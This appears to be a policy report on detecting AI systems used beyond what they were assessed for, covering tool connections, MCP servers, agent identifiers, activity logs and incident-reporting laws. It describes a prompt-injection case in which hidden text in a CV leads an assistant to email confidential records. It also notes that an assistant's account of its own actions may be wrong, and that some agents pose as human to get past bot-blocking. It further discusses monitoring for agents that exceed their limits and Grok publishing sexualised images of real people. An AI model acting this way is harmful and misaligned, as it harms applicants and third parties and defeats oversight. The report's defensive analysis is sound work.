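On HealthBench, a set of difficult medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra work helps most when an agent can check its results, such as by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak.

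Scaffolds may also affect safety scores less than they affect ability. Starace cites a study by Gringras of six leading models and 62,808 observations, which found only small effects on safety scores once the question format was the same. That is reassuring about refusals and similar behaviour, but a model that behaves as before can still do more damage if it has access to more tools and systems.

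In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40%, but AISI has since seen signs that this advantage is shrinking. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the test had become too easy, or developers had not yet built scaffolds for the newest models.

### Testing a system against its own assessment

The provider of the workplace assistant can find out what the database connection changed by comparing the connected assistant with the provider's own file. The provider would first list every tool, its version, the account it acts under, what that account can read, change, delete or send, and whether a person must approve each action. The employer would have to supply much of this information, because its IT department made the connection.

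The provider would then rerun the original drafting tests with the tools attached, using the same model version and token budget. As in the tests for model changes, it should also rerun the old configuration and compare the results prompt by prompt, because *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a scaffold can change which tasks a system solves without raising its total score.

Someone should also read a sample of the transcripts. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) looked at how agents answer questions about research code. Claude Opus 4.5 took its answers from a picture of a chart in 3% of runs with one scaffold and 62% with another. An assessor who had checked for errors in reading text would have missed most of the new kinds of failure.

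The original tests contain nothing about changing an applicant's record, so the provider has to write new ones. For each action that the connection allows, it could check that the assistant:

- does it correctly when an employee asks
- does not do it when nobody has asked
- does not do it when a CV contains hidden text telling it to.

The tests should run on a copy of the database, and the tester should inspect the records afterwards, because the assistant's account of what it did may be wrong.

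Even if the assistant makes no unauthorised change in 300 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, because a system with that rate would get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 800 applications a month, a 1% rate would mean about eight unauthorised changes. If the assistant only needs to read records, removing its permission to write is easier and safer than relying on such tests.

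### Why nobody can test every combination

If a provider offers 20 tools that each customer can switch on or off, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, because each tool doubles the number. Testing each combination with 100 prompts would take about 105 million runs and cost over $10 million at ten cents a run. This count leaves out variation in the order in which an agent calls its tools, the token budget and the model version.

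Some dangers arise only when an assistant has three particular tools, so testing tools in pairs would miss them. Suppose one tool reads incoming CVs, another reads confidential records and a third sends email. Hidden instructions in a CV could make the assistant email the records to a stranger. With any two of these tools, the attack fails because the assistant lacks the hostile text, the records or a way to send them. With 20 tools, there are 190 pairs but 1,140 sets of three, and the provider would need to test every set of three to be sure of including this one.

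A test with all 20 tools switched on would include any given combination of tools, but it may not show how the assistant behaves with only five. It is more practical for the provider to approve a few configurations that customers need, test those thoroughly and block the rest. The provider can also use permissions to rule out whole groups of combinations. If a person must approve every email from an assistant that reads both CVs and confidential records, the provider needs to test that one control in many settings rather than test a million combinations.

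### Specialised models and general agents

Some tools are themselves AI models, such as the specialised models scientists use to work with biological or chemical data. People have usually needed training to get useful results from these models, but a general-purpose agent can now operate them for its user. AISI expects these "science agents" to speed up research and to let people without deep knowledge of the field do some tasks.

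Assessors may assume expert users when they assess a specialised model, and assume that no such model is available when they assess an agent. Connecting the two makes both assumptions false, although neither model has changed. Assessors would need to test the combination with the kind of users the provider expects, and decide who may have access to it. Restricting access to the specialised model may not be enough, because an agent might be able to re-create it. In October 2026 AISI published a study of whether coding agents can re-create published biological AI tools from limited information.

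### A hospital where one update changes four systems

Connections can also change a system that nobody has touched. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors, each with its own assessment:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before surgery.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, and is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high-risk.
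- System C watches patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they get worse. It needs less evidence to do so for high-risk patients.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from System C's estimates.

System A's vendor then recalibrates it on newer data from a larger group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had planned for such updates, so this change alone probably does not count as a substantial modification.

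In an invented example, the high-risk class starts at 10%, and the update lowers System A's risk estimate for an 80-year-old from 12% to 8%, so the patient is no longer classed as high-risk. System C raises an alarm for high-risk patients when their estimated chance of deterioration reaches 20%, but waits until 30% for everyone else. If this patient's estimated chance reaches 25% after surgery, System C would have called a nurse under the old classification but would not under the new one. System B would also have been less cautious during the operation. If the risk class affects the estimates that System C passes on, the patient's bed and discharge date could change as well.

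The new score of 8% may well be more accurate. But System C's vendor validated the 30% threshold on patients whom the old System A had rated as low-risk, and few of them may have been 80 years old. Nobody has tested whether the threshold is safe for the new group.

Each vendor could check its own product and find nothing wrong, because System A has become more accurate and the other three systems haven't changed. The hospital can find the problem by running the old and new versions of System A on the same past patients, passing both sets of scores through the other systems and comparing the alarms. Doctors can then check what happened to the patients whose alarms changed. The hospital should do this before it installs the update. To know which systems to include, it needs a list of those that use System A's scores.

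## What outsiders can see of tools and agents

A hospital can ask its own staff and vendors which systems use System A's scores, but regulators, researchers and the companies whose software an agent accesses usually cannot. They have to rely on the tools that developers publish, how agents identify themselves to other software, and what companies disclose about their products.

### How MCP connects a model to tools

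An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools to AI systems. If the IT department used MCP to connect the workplace assistant to the applicant database, a request would go through these steps:

1. The assistant's software asks the server which tools it has. The server returns each tool's name, a description and the inputs it needs. One tool might read an applicant's record and another might change the applicant's status.
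2. The software passes this list to the model, along with the employee's request.
3. The model replies with the name of a tool and the inputs for it, such as an applicant's number.
4. The software sends the call to the server, which fetches the record and returns it.
5. The model uses the record in its answer or calls another tool.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) explains that MCP leaves access control to existing standards. The main one is OAuth, under which the assistant presents a digital token that determines what it may do.

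The server supplies the list of tools, so whoever runs it can add a tool later without changing the assistant. An assessment that recorded only "connected to the applicant database" could then go out of date even if the assistant's provider does nothing.

Developers publish many servers for others to use, mostly on the code-sharing site GitHub or in searchable catalogues called registries. Stein's method is possible because anyone can read these listings.

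### Counting public tools

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star (a user's bookmark), then added servers from Smithery, a large registry, and from two published lists. Many of the 73,338 candidates were only documentation or unrelated code. After a language model checked the candidates and Stein dropped those without clearly defined tools, 19,388 servers remained. They offered 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

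The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then classified each tool by whether it perceives, reasons or acts, and by the kind of work it supports. It also classified each server by whether it gives access to a narrow environment, such as one company's database, or a general one, such as the whole web. Graduates in machine learning classified samples for comparison. They agreed with Claude 81% of the time on perception, reasoning and action, but only 72% on narrow and general, so the findings about general-purpose tools are less certain.

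Stein estimated use from monthly download figures for 3,854 of the servers, taken from NPM and PyPI, two sites from which programmers install software. Downloads rose from about 80,000 a month in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. The growth of action tools noted earlier, from 27% to 65% of use, came mainly from general-purpose tools that control a web browser or a whole computer.

That percentage depends on a rough assumption. The download figures are for whole servers, so Stein counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool that reads records and nine that change them, and 1,000 people install it only to read, the count would be 9,000 uses of action tools and 1,000 of perception tools.

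Thirteen servers accounted for 79% of the NPM downloads, so one wrong label on a popular server could noticeably change the result. Among servers published by registered companies, the share of action tools rose even more, from 21% to 71%. But these servers supplied more than half of all downloads, so they are not an independent check on the overall result. A shift towards action tools seems likely, but its exact size is uncertain.

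The figures cover programmers better than office workers. They leave out remote servers and the ready-made connectors that people switch on in a chatbot's settings, which is how many office workers would add a tool. Software and IT tools made up 90% of downloads, compared with 80% of the uses that Smithery recorded. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

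A regulator interested in recruitment would find little to examine. Only 201 servers, about 1% of the total, were in the category that covers education, HR and professional development, and they accounted for less than 1% of downloads. The classification is reliable only for such broad categories, so it can't be used to count recruiting tools separately, but an official could read all 201 descriptions in a few days.

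Stein also recorded each server's tools only once. If a developer later gave a read-only server a tool that changes records, the study would not show it. Repeating the collection every month would fix this for public servers. It would not help if agents came to build their own tools, and coding agents already help write many of the public ones. The share of new servers with signs of help from coding agents in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

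### The payments trial

The method has worked best in Stein's trial on payments, part of a continuing collaboration between AISI and the Bank of England. Claude sorted servers by how much control over money they gave an agent. Some only displayed invoices, some created payment requests, some paid through a company such as PayPal, and some sent money directly. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

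As with the calendar tools, the public listings gave early warning. A tool that gave agents a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025. An official version followed in April, and Coinbase announced agent wallets on its website in the middle of the year. Surveys of regulated companies had still not detected them when Stein wrote the study.

The count gives the authorities some idea of what to ask banks and payment companies about, but it does not show that agents made more payments or that any bank let an agent do more than it was assessed for.

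### How an identifier could carry an assessed use

Tool counts describe agents in general, but tracing a particular action requires knowing which agent took it. Alan Chan and colleagues developed the main proposals in three papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) examined identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed giving an identifier to each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, so that anyone dealing with it could look up facts such as its safety certifications. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) extended the idea to shared systems, external to the agents, that attribute actions, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm.

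For the workplace assistant, an identifier could point to a record containing:

- the provider, the employer and someone who can switch the assistant off
- the model version
- the assessed purpose, drafting documents
- the assessed tools, in this case only the document editor
- the date of the assessment.

When the assistant first tried to read an applicant's record, it would send its identifier with the request. The applicant database would use the identifier to look up the assistant's assessment record, find that the assessment did not cover this connection, and refuse the request or alert someone. The database could do this without access to the prompt or any information about the ranking task.

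The check would fail if the assessed tools already included the database. Suppose the provider assessed the assistant for writing interview invitations, which requires it to read applicants' names and contact details. If HR staff then asked it to rank the applicants, it might read the same records with the same calls. The identifier would show that the assistant is allowed to use the database, but not what staff want the data for.

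### Signed web requests

An identifier is not much use if any program can copy it. Web browsers and other programs already send websites a label called a User-Agent string, which might name the Chrome browser, but a program can put any text there.

A digital signature is much harder to fake. The agent's developer creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to calculate a signature from parts of the request, such as the web address and the time. The website checks the signature with the public key. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key, and changing the signed parts makes the signature invalid. The HTTP Message Signatures standard describes how to do this.

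OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests in this way, so a website can confirm that they came from that product. The website cannot learn from the signature who gave the agent its task or what the task is. A developer could include an assessment record's identifier in the signed parts of the request. This would prevent anyone from swapping in another system's record, but the website would still have to trust whoever wrote the record.

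### What activity logs need to contain

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post on agent security, describes how people often give their own passwords to agents. If the recruiting agent logs in to the applicant database as an HR employee, the database will log the agent's activity under the employee's name. An auditor might become suspicious if the "employee" opened 400 records in a minute, but a slower agent would look like a person.

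NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. A log entry could then record the agent, the person it acted for, the tool it called and the result. An auditor could compare those entries with the list of assessed tools.

The operator could still edit the log afterwards. A common protection is to include in each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. Changing an old entry then changes every later code, so someone else who holds a copy of the latest code can detect the edit. This does not reveal actions that the software never recorded.

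Recorded approvals also need careful reading. NIST warns that agents which ask for permission too often train people to click "allow" without thinking.

### What agents disclose in practice

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked up 45 kinds of information about each of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations, and gave the developers four weeks to send corrections. Only four developers sent substantive comments.

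| What the Index found | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Support MCP | 20 |
| Have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish a stable User-Agent string and network addresses, so that websites can recognise them | 7 |
| Use a User-Agent string like Chrome's and connect from home or local networks | 6 |
| Sign their requests | 1 |
| Offer users no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when they reach a limit | 12 |
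| Have a published safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |

Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents' behaviour, so some of the 21 may identify themselves even though their developers have not documented it. The Index also leaves out agents that companies build for internal use and those designed for a single field. If the employer built its own recruiting agent, or bought one that only does recruiting, the agent would not be listed.

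Developers and operators have reasons to leave an agent unidentified. Many websites block automated visitors, so an agent that looks like a person can complete more tasks. The developer of the agent Browser Use advertises that it gets past bot-blocking systems and browses "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for a user, so they don't have to follow the instructions websites publish for automated visitors.

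Perplexity's argument has some force when a person asks an agent to read one public page. It is much weaker when the agent reads hundreds of applicants' files in a database, because the database's owner may have agreed to let only certain employees see them.

Business platforms usually leave it to their customers to tell people that they are dealing with AI. In the running example, that customer would be the employer, which has a reason not to disclose this. If the assistant presented a record marked "drafting only" every time it fetched a CV, the database's owner would have evidence that the employer had exceeded the assessment. An honest employer might also object to an identifier that lets outside companies track what its staff are doing.

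Tool hosts can counter these incentives by refusing access to agents that do not identify themselves. This works if the agent connects through MCP or an API, where the host issues the credentials, but less well if the agent controls a browser in which an employee has already logged in.

### Who would issue the identifiers

An employer can issue identifiers for agents on its own network, much as it issues staff accounts. The developer of a public agent can do the same, as OpenAI does when it publishes a key for ChatGPT Agent. In both cases the employer or developer would be describing its own system, so outsiders would still lack an independent statement of what an assessment covered. An assessor or a public authority could sign that statement, but someone would have to update it after each new assessment and withdraw it when it expired.

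PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the federal government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies.

NIST's work is at an early stage too. In February 2026 Booth and colleagues asked the public what information an agent's identity should include, whether that identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how to make logs tamper-proof. They also asked whether permissions could change automatically when an agent gets new tools, and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. Their paper does not mention use beyond what a system was assessed for, but these last two questions come closest to it.

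The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NIST centre responsible, NCCoE, has a project page titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's term for AI). The centre has published a summary of the comments and is still inviting more, but it has not yet produced a draft project description. NIST staff have meanwhile written about the underlying security problems and, in October, about design principles (Booth, 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*). The centre also plans a practice guide with worked examples that companies could copy, but it is still some way off.

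The project will at first cover only agents inside organisations, not those that arrive from untrusted sources. It would cover the workplace assistant and the employer's recruiting agent, but not an agent that an applicant uses to apply. NIST notes that companies have little or no control over the identity of consumers' agents. Even inside a company, it is hard to keep a central register of agents that run on employees' own computers.

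### Open-source intelligence

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, propose an international body, independent of AI developers, that would detect AI systems operating outside human control. It would use open-source intelligence, drawing on public records, websites and leaked data as intelligence analysts and journalists already do. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed 14 experts and listed 12 kinds of observable trace, rating each for how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would reveal.

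Most of this concerns dangers more extreme than an unapproved CV ranking. But one of the two threats they describe is an agent that exceeds its intended limits after an institution legitimately deploys it. They consider this the more urgent of the two because it requires no new capabilities.

Several of the traces could also reveal use beyond an assessment. Public procurement records might show that a city council bought a drafting assistant and later paid to connect it to its recruitment system. Code that staff publish on GitHub might show the same connection. Bollinger and colleagues rate both kinds of record as highly feasible to monitor and of medium value. That seems right for public bodies, but private employers publish far less about what they buy.

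They give their highest ratings to transcripts that users post of AI systems behaving badly, and say that an existing observatory has documented hundreds of incidents this way. These transcripts are less useful for finding repurposing, because people post conversations that surprise or annoy them, and an HR employee who gets a helpful ranking has no reason to post it.

Bollinger and colleagues overstate the case for network monitoring. They call traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models the "single most reliable" detection point, and say that outsiders can monitor it without privileged access. Yet they rate its feasibility as only medium and describe it as close to signals intelligence (intercepting communications). Cloud companies and network operators can see this traffic, but a research group generally cannot. Even if it could, it would not be able to tell the task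 from the destination, because the workplace assistant sends its requests to the same model developer whether it is writing a letter or ranking applicants. Encryption also hides the text of the requests.

Bollinger and colleagues call open sources "complementary, not primary", and acknowledge that nobody has tested their methods on a real case of lost control, because nobody has confirmed one. They also expect outsiders to see less as more agents run on local machines. Their proposal is more convincing as a way to decide where to investigate than as a way to detect misuse as it happens.

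The experts reported that as agents prove useful, people check their output less carefully and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. To detect this with the recruiting agent, a monitor would have to watch how HR staff respond to the agent as well as what it does. Public records will not show how staff respond, but an inspector could ask them how often they changed a ranking in the past month.

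### What each method would reveal about the workplace assistant

The table assumes that another company runs the applicant database, and that the employer does not announce any of the changes.

| Method | HR staff paste in CVs | IT connects the database | The recruiting agent calls the assistant | The model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tool data | Nothing | That such a connector exists, if it is public, but not that this employer uses it | Nothing | Nothing |
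| Identifier linked to an assessment record | Nothing, because the assistant calls no outside tool | A mismatch at the first call, if the database checks the record | That the caller is an agent, if it identifies itself | A new version number, if someone updates the record |
| Signed requests | Nothing | Which product is calling the database | Which agent sent the request | Nothing |
| Logs kept by the database company | Nothing | Which records the assistant read or changed, if it has its own account | Perhaps a jump in activity | Nothing |
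| The AI Agent Index | Nothing | Whether a listed product supports MCP | Whether a listed agent normally identifies itself | Perhaps the model family at the time of the survey |
| Open-source intelligence | Nothing, unless someone talks or posts about it | Perhaps a public contract or published code | Perhaps a supplier's announcement | Perhaps a supplier's announcement |

The first column is almost empty because pasting text into a chat window leaves no trace outside the provider, the model developer and the employer. The provider might find the rankings in its usage logs, but an outside authority would have to ask the provider or the employer, or hear from an employee.

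The database connection is much easier to find, and the database company is the outsider best placed to notice it. The company could refuse shared passwords, give every agent a separate account, and ask the employer what the agent's assessment covered before allowing access. The employer could answer falsely, but it would have to look at the assessment first, which its IT department may never have done. A company that sells its database to hundreds of employers could ask all of them this question without waiting for a regulator or NIST's guide.

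## Whether incident reports reveal use beyond the assessment in time

The outside methods would not show HR staff pasting CVs into the workplace assistant, but an authority might still hear of it if something went wrong. Suppose the assistant ranks applicants with employment gaps near the bottom. An applicant who took two years off to care for a parent learns of this from someone inside the company and complains. The complaint could lead an official to discover a use that nobody had assessed.

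According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the European Commission's draft guidance on incident reporting lists early warning for authorities among its purposes. An incident report can give that warning only if it contains enough detail to show that the system was being used in a new way, and if it arrives before many other people have suffered the same harm.

### What a report has to contain

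An official who reads only that "an AI tool treated an applicant unfairly" cannot tell whether the employer used the tool beyond what it was assessed for, even if the statement is true. The report should also include the provider's stated purpose, which was drafting documents, the task staff were actually using the tool for, the model version and the attached tools. These details matter because pasted CVs, a new database connection and a model update could all lead to the same complaint, but each needs a different remedy.

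The official also needs to know how often people use the system for each task. Suppose the assistant handles 200,000 conversations in a month, of which 1,000 rank CVs, and the provider receives nine complaints about letters and three about rankings. That is 3 complaints per 1,000 rankings and about 0.05 per 1,000 other conversations, so a ranking is about 66 times as likely to lead to a complaint, even though letters drew more complaints in total. Three complaints are too few for a precise rate, but even a cautious estimate would put the rate for rankings at more than ten times the rate for other conversations.

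Public collections of incidents rarely have all this information. The nonprofit AI Incident Database groups press reports into incidents and records the date, the alleged developer and deployer, and the people allegedly harmed. Researchers have added details to some entries, such as the system's goal and the likely technical cause of the failure. But the database's editors usually cannot give a model version or a list of tools unless a journalist has published them.

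The OECD also runs an incident monitor that draws on news stories, and in 2025 it proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, including the harm, the industry and the system's task. Someone could compare that task with the provider's description of the product, but the framework does not include a running count of uses. Few newspapers would report an ordinary case, such as an AI office assistant ranking a qualified applicant 40th, so collections based on news miss most of these cases.

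### What the reporting laws require

Companies have information that journalists lack, and four recent schemes require some companies to report it. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems. A separate duty covers the most powerful general-purpose models, and the EU's voluntary code of practice explains how their developers can meet it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

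| | AI Act, Article 73 | EU code for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of the most powerful models that have signed the code | Frontier developers; members of the public may also report | Frontier developers; members of the public may also report |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of stolen models, loss of control or deception by a model | Much the same as in California |
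| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringements | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| What the public sees | Authorities must protect confidential information | No general right to see reports | No individual reports; an anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | No individual reports; an anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 |
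| Status in December 2026 | Formally in application, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 | The legal duty has applied since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that make a system high-risk were postponed and do not apply yet, so providers appear to have nothing to report under it. Even once those rules apply, Article 73 would not cover the workplace assistant as long as its provider classifies it as a drafting product.

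For covered systems, a report starts an inquiry. The provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. Even a brief report could therefore lead an investigator to the system's documentation and logs. The Commission's draft reporting template has a section for data about the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* (2025), and the model version would fit there.

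The American forms require little information. California's SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. New York requires the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer could complete either form without mentioning the model version, the tools or the purpose. Both states also require developers to publish a model's intended uses when they release it, so an official could compare those uses with the description of an incident if it is detailed enough.

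New York could improve its form without a new law, because the state's new oversight office may add reporting requirements, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But a better form still wouldn't lead to reports of cases like the CV rankings, because the thresholds are too high. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An assistant could unfairly reject thousands of applicants without coming close to either figure.

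Outsiders will not be able to check what the reports contain. California will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions, but not with people who make public records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The state's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027. A summary that only counted incidents by type of harm would not show whether any involved a new use.

The EU code for general-purpose models requires more from developers that have signed it. They must identify the model, describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause. They must also report related patterns from their monitoring, which can include near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report. But a developer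 may know little about an incident in another company's product, for the same reasons it often cannot tell how customers use its model.

### What medical device reports have shown

Medical devices give a better idea of how such reporting works over time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps MAUDE, a public database of reports about them. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Each device also has an intended use on file, so an investigator only needs to find out how the device was actually used to compare the two.

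Incident reports often contain too little information to show whether an AI system was used beyond its assessment. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. The reviewers judged that AI might have contributed to 108 of the events, about a quarter. In another 148, about a third, the report did not contain enough information to tell. If a specialist cannot tell whether the AI played any part, the report is unlikely to show whether a doctor was using it on the wrong kind of patient. A useful report would also have to identify the software version, because the FDA lets manufacturers make some changes under plans it has approved in advance.

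Reports of problems with how people used a device are rare but seem important. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 safety events involving devices based on machine learning. Only 7% involved a problem with use, such as a user's error, and the rest involved the device or its data. But events with use problems were about four times as likely to have harmed someone. This may partly reflect what people choose to report, since a manufacturer can find a technical fault before anyone is hurt but usually hears about misuse only afterwards. Either way, the finding makes incident reports less promising as an early warning of new uses.

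Most AI medical devices have few incident reports or none. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined reports on devices that the FDA authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all of them. A device with no reports may be safe, rarely used, or making errors that nobody has recognised. Readers can't tell which from the database of these reports because it doesn't record how often each device is used. The FDA warns against using it to calculate rates of harm.

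Recalls are a stronger signal, because someone has confirmed a problem. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025) linked 60 of 950 devices authorised by November 2024 to 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so manufacturers and the FDA can find some faults fairly quickly. But a recall for a measurement error shows that a product did its assigned job badly. If a hospital uses a sound product for a different job, the manufacturer has no defect to recall it for.

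### Tesla's Autopilot

Crash reports revealed that drivers were using Tesla's Autopilot outside the conditions it was designed for. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it at all times. Tesla's instructions also restrict where drivers should use the steering function.

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway in Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, concluded in September 2017 that Autopilot's design had let the driver rely on it too heavily and use it in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. The board recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they designed them for. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had already closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding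 a defect.

NHTSA began a new investigation in August 2021, after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles were responding to earlier accidents. Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023, more than seven years after the Florida crash. It acknowledged in the recall notice that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it, and sent out a software update with more warnings and checks on drivers' attention.

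When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 reported crashes. It found recurring patterns in 467 of them:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid.
- In 145, the car left the road where tyres had little grip, such as on wet surfaces.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the steering function without meaning to.

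NHTSA also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. At the same time, it opened another inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because updated cars were still crashing. Drivers also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

The incident revealed the problem early enough that much of the later harm could have been prevented, but the regulator and the company took years to act on it. The Safety Board had published its findings by 2017, so a faster report would not have helped much.

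A company can miss many incidents even when its products transmit data automatically. In the same investigation, NHTSA found that Tesla mostly learned of crashes in which an airbag or similar device had deployed. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that US police record, and a damaged antenna or poor mobile connection could prevent the car from reporting even those.

Since June 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a driving aid was in use within the previous 30 seconds. The form has fields for the software version, whether the car was within its design conditions, and a description of the crash. These details could reveal use beyond an assessment, but they are the three items that companies may ask NHTSA to keep from the public, and Tesla has routinely done so.

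The reports do not include the miles driven either. Tesla publishes its own figures for miles per crash, but drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where all cars crash less often. To find out how dangerous the unapproved uses are, a regulator would need to know how many miles people drive with Autopilot outside its design conditions.

### Grok's image editing on X

Regulators learned much faster of a new function in Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, because its results appeared in public. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them or put them in a sexual pose, and Grok would publish the altered image in reply. Many of the victims were women, and some were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the campaign group Center for Countering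 Digital Hate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation to paying users. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. X then announced further restrictions, but a European Commission official said these restrictions had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*.

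The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms that is separate from the AI Act. The law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, and before they introduce a function that could seriously affect those risks. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the inquiry will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, and whether it sent the Commission the required risk assessment beforehand. These are suspicions, and the Commission has not yet ruled on them.

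Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, although it was part of the platform. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". On this account, X underestimated the risk of image editing and also left the whole chatbot out of its assessments. Vergnolle wants the Commission to make clear that platforms cannot leave out built-in services as they choose.

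The Commission also extended an older investigation into how X recommends posts. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the older investigation now covers X's recent switch to a recommendation system based on Grok. The switch changes what every user of the platform sees, but it caused no comparable scandal and might have drawn much less attention without the images.

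The image-editing case was still open in early December 2026. X is contesting a €120 million fine in the EU's General Court, with the support of the US Justice Department, but that fine comes from a different investigation (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X after the US backs*). An EU ban on AI systems that create such images took effect on 2 December.

### How much harm comes before the first report

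Grok's replies were visible to anyone, but few systems work in public. A simple calculation shows how much harm can occur before an authority hears anything. Let *h* be the chance that one use of a system causes harm, and *p* the chance that someone reports that harm. If the uses are independent, the first report will arrive on average after

1 / (*h* × *p*)

uses. By then 1/*p* people will on average have suffered harm, including the person in the report. That number does not depend on *h*. A more dangerous system produces its first report sooner, but by then it has harmed the same number of people on average.

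Suppose one CV ranking in 1,000 unfairly denies someone a job, and one in 20 of those people complains to an authority. The first complaint would arrive after about 20,000 rankings, by which time about 20 people would have been unfairly denied jobs. If all the provider's customers together produced 1,000 rankings a month, this would take about 20 months, and the chance of no complaint in the first year would be about 55%. California's deadline is 12 days longer than New York's, but that difference hardly matters compared with such a delay, especially since neither deadline starts until the developer knows of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened.

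An estimate that one victim in 20 reports the harm may be too optimistic for hiring, since rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them, while a driver in a crash knows that the car hit something. People can also report a problem without recognising its cause, as they did with the hospital devices.

Some repurposing causes no incident for years. If the assistant happened to rank CVs well, nobody would complain, and the employer might let it handle more and more of the hiring. The lack of incidents would be evidence that the assistant had done little visible harm so far, but not of how it would rank applicants with unusual careers who had not yet applied, or how the next model version would perform.

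### Near misses and other replies

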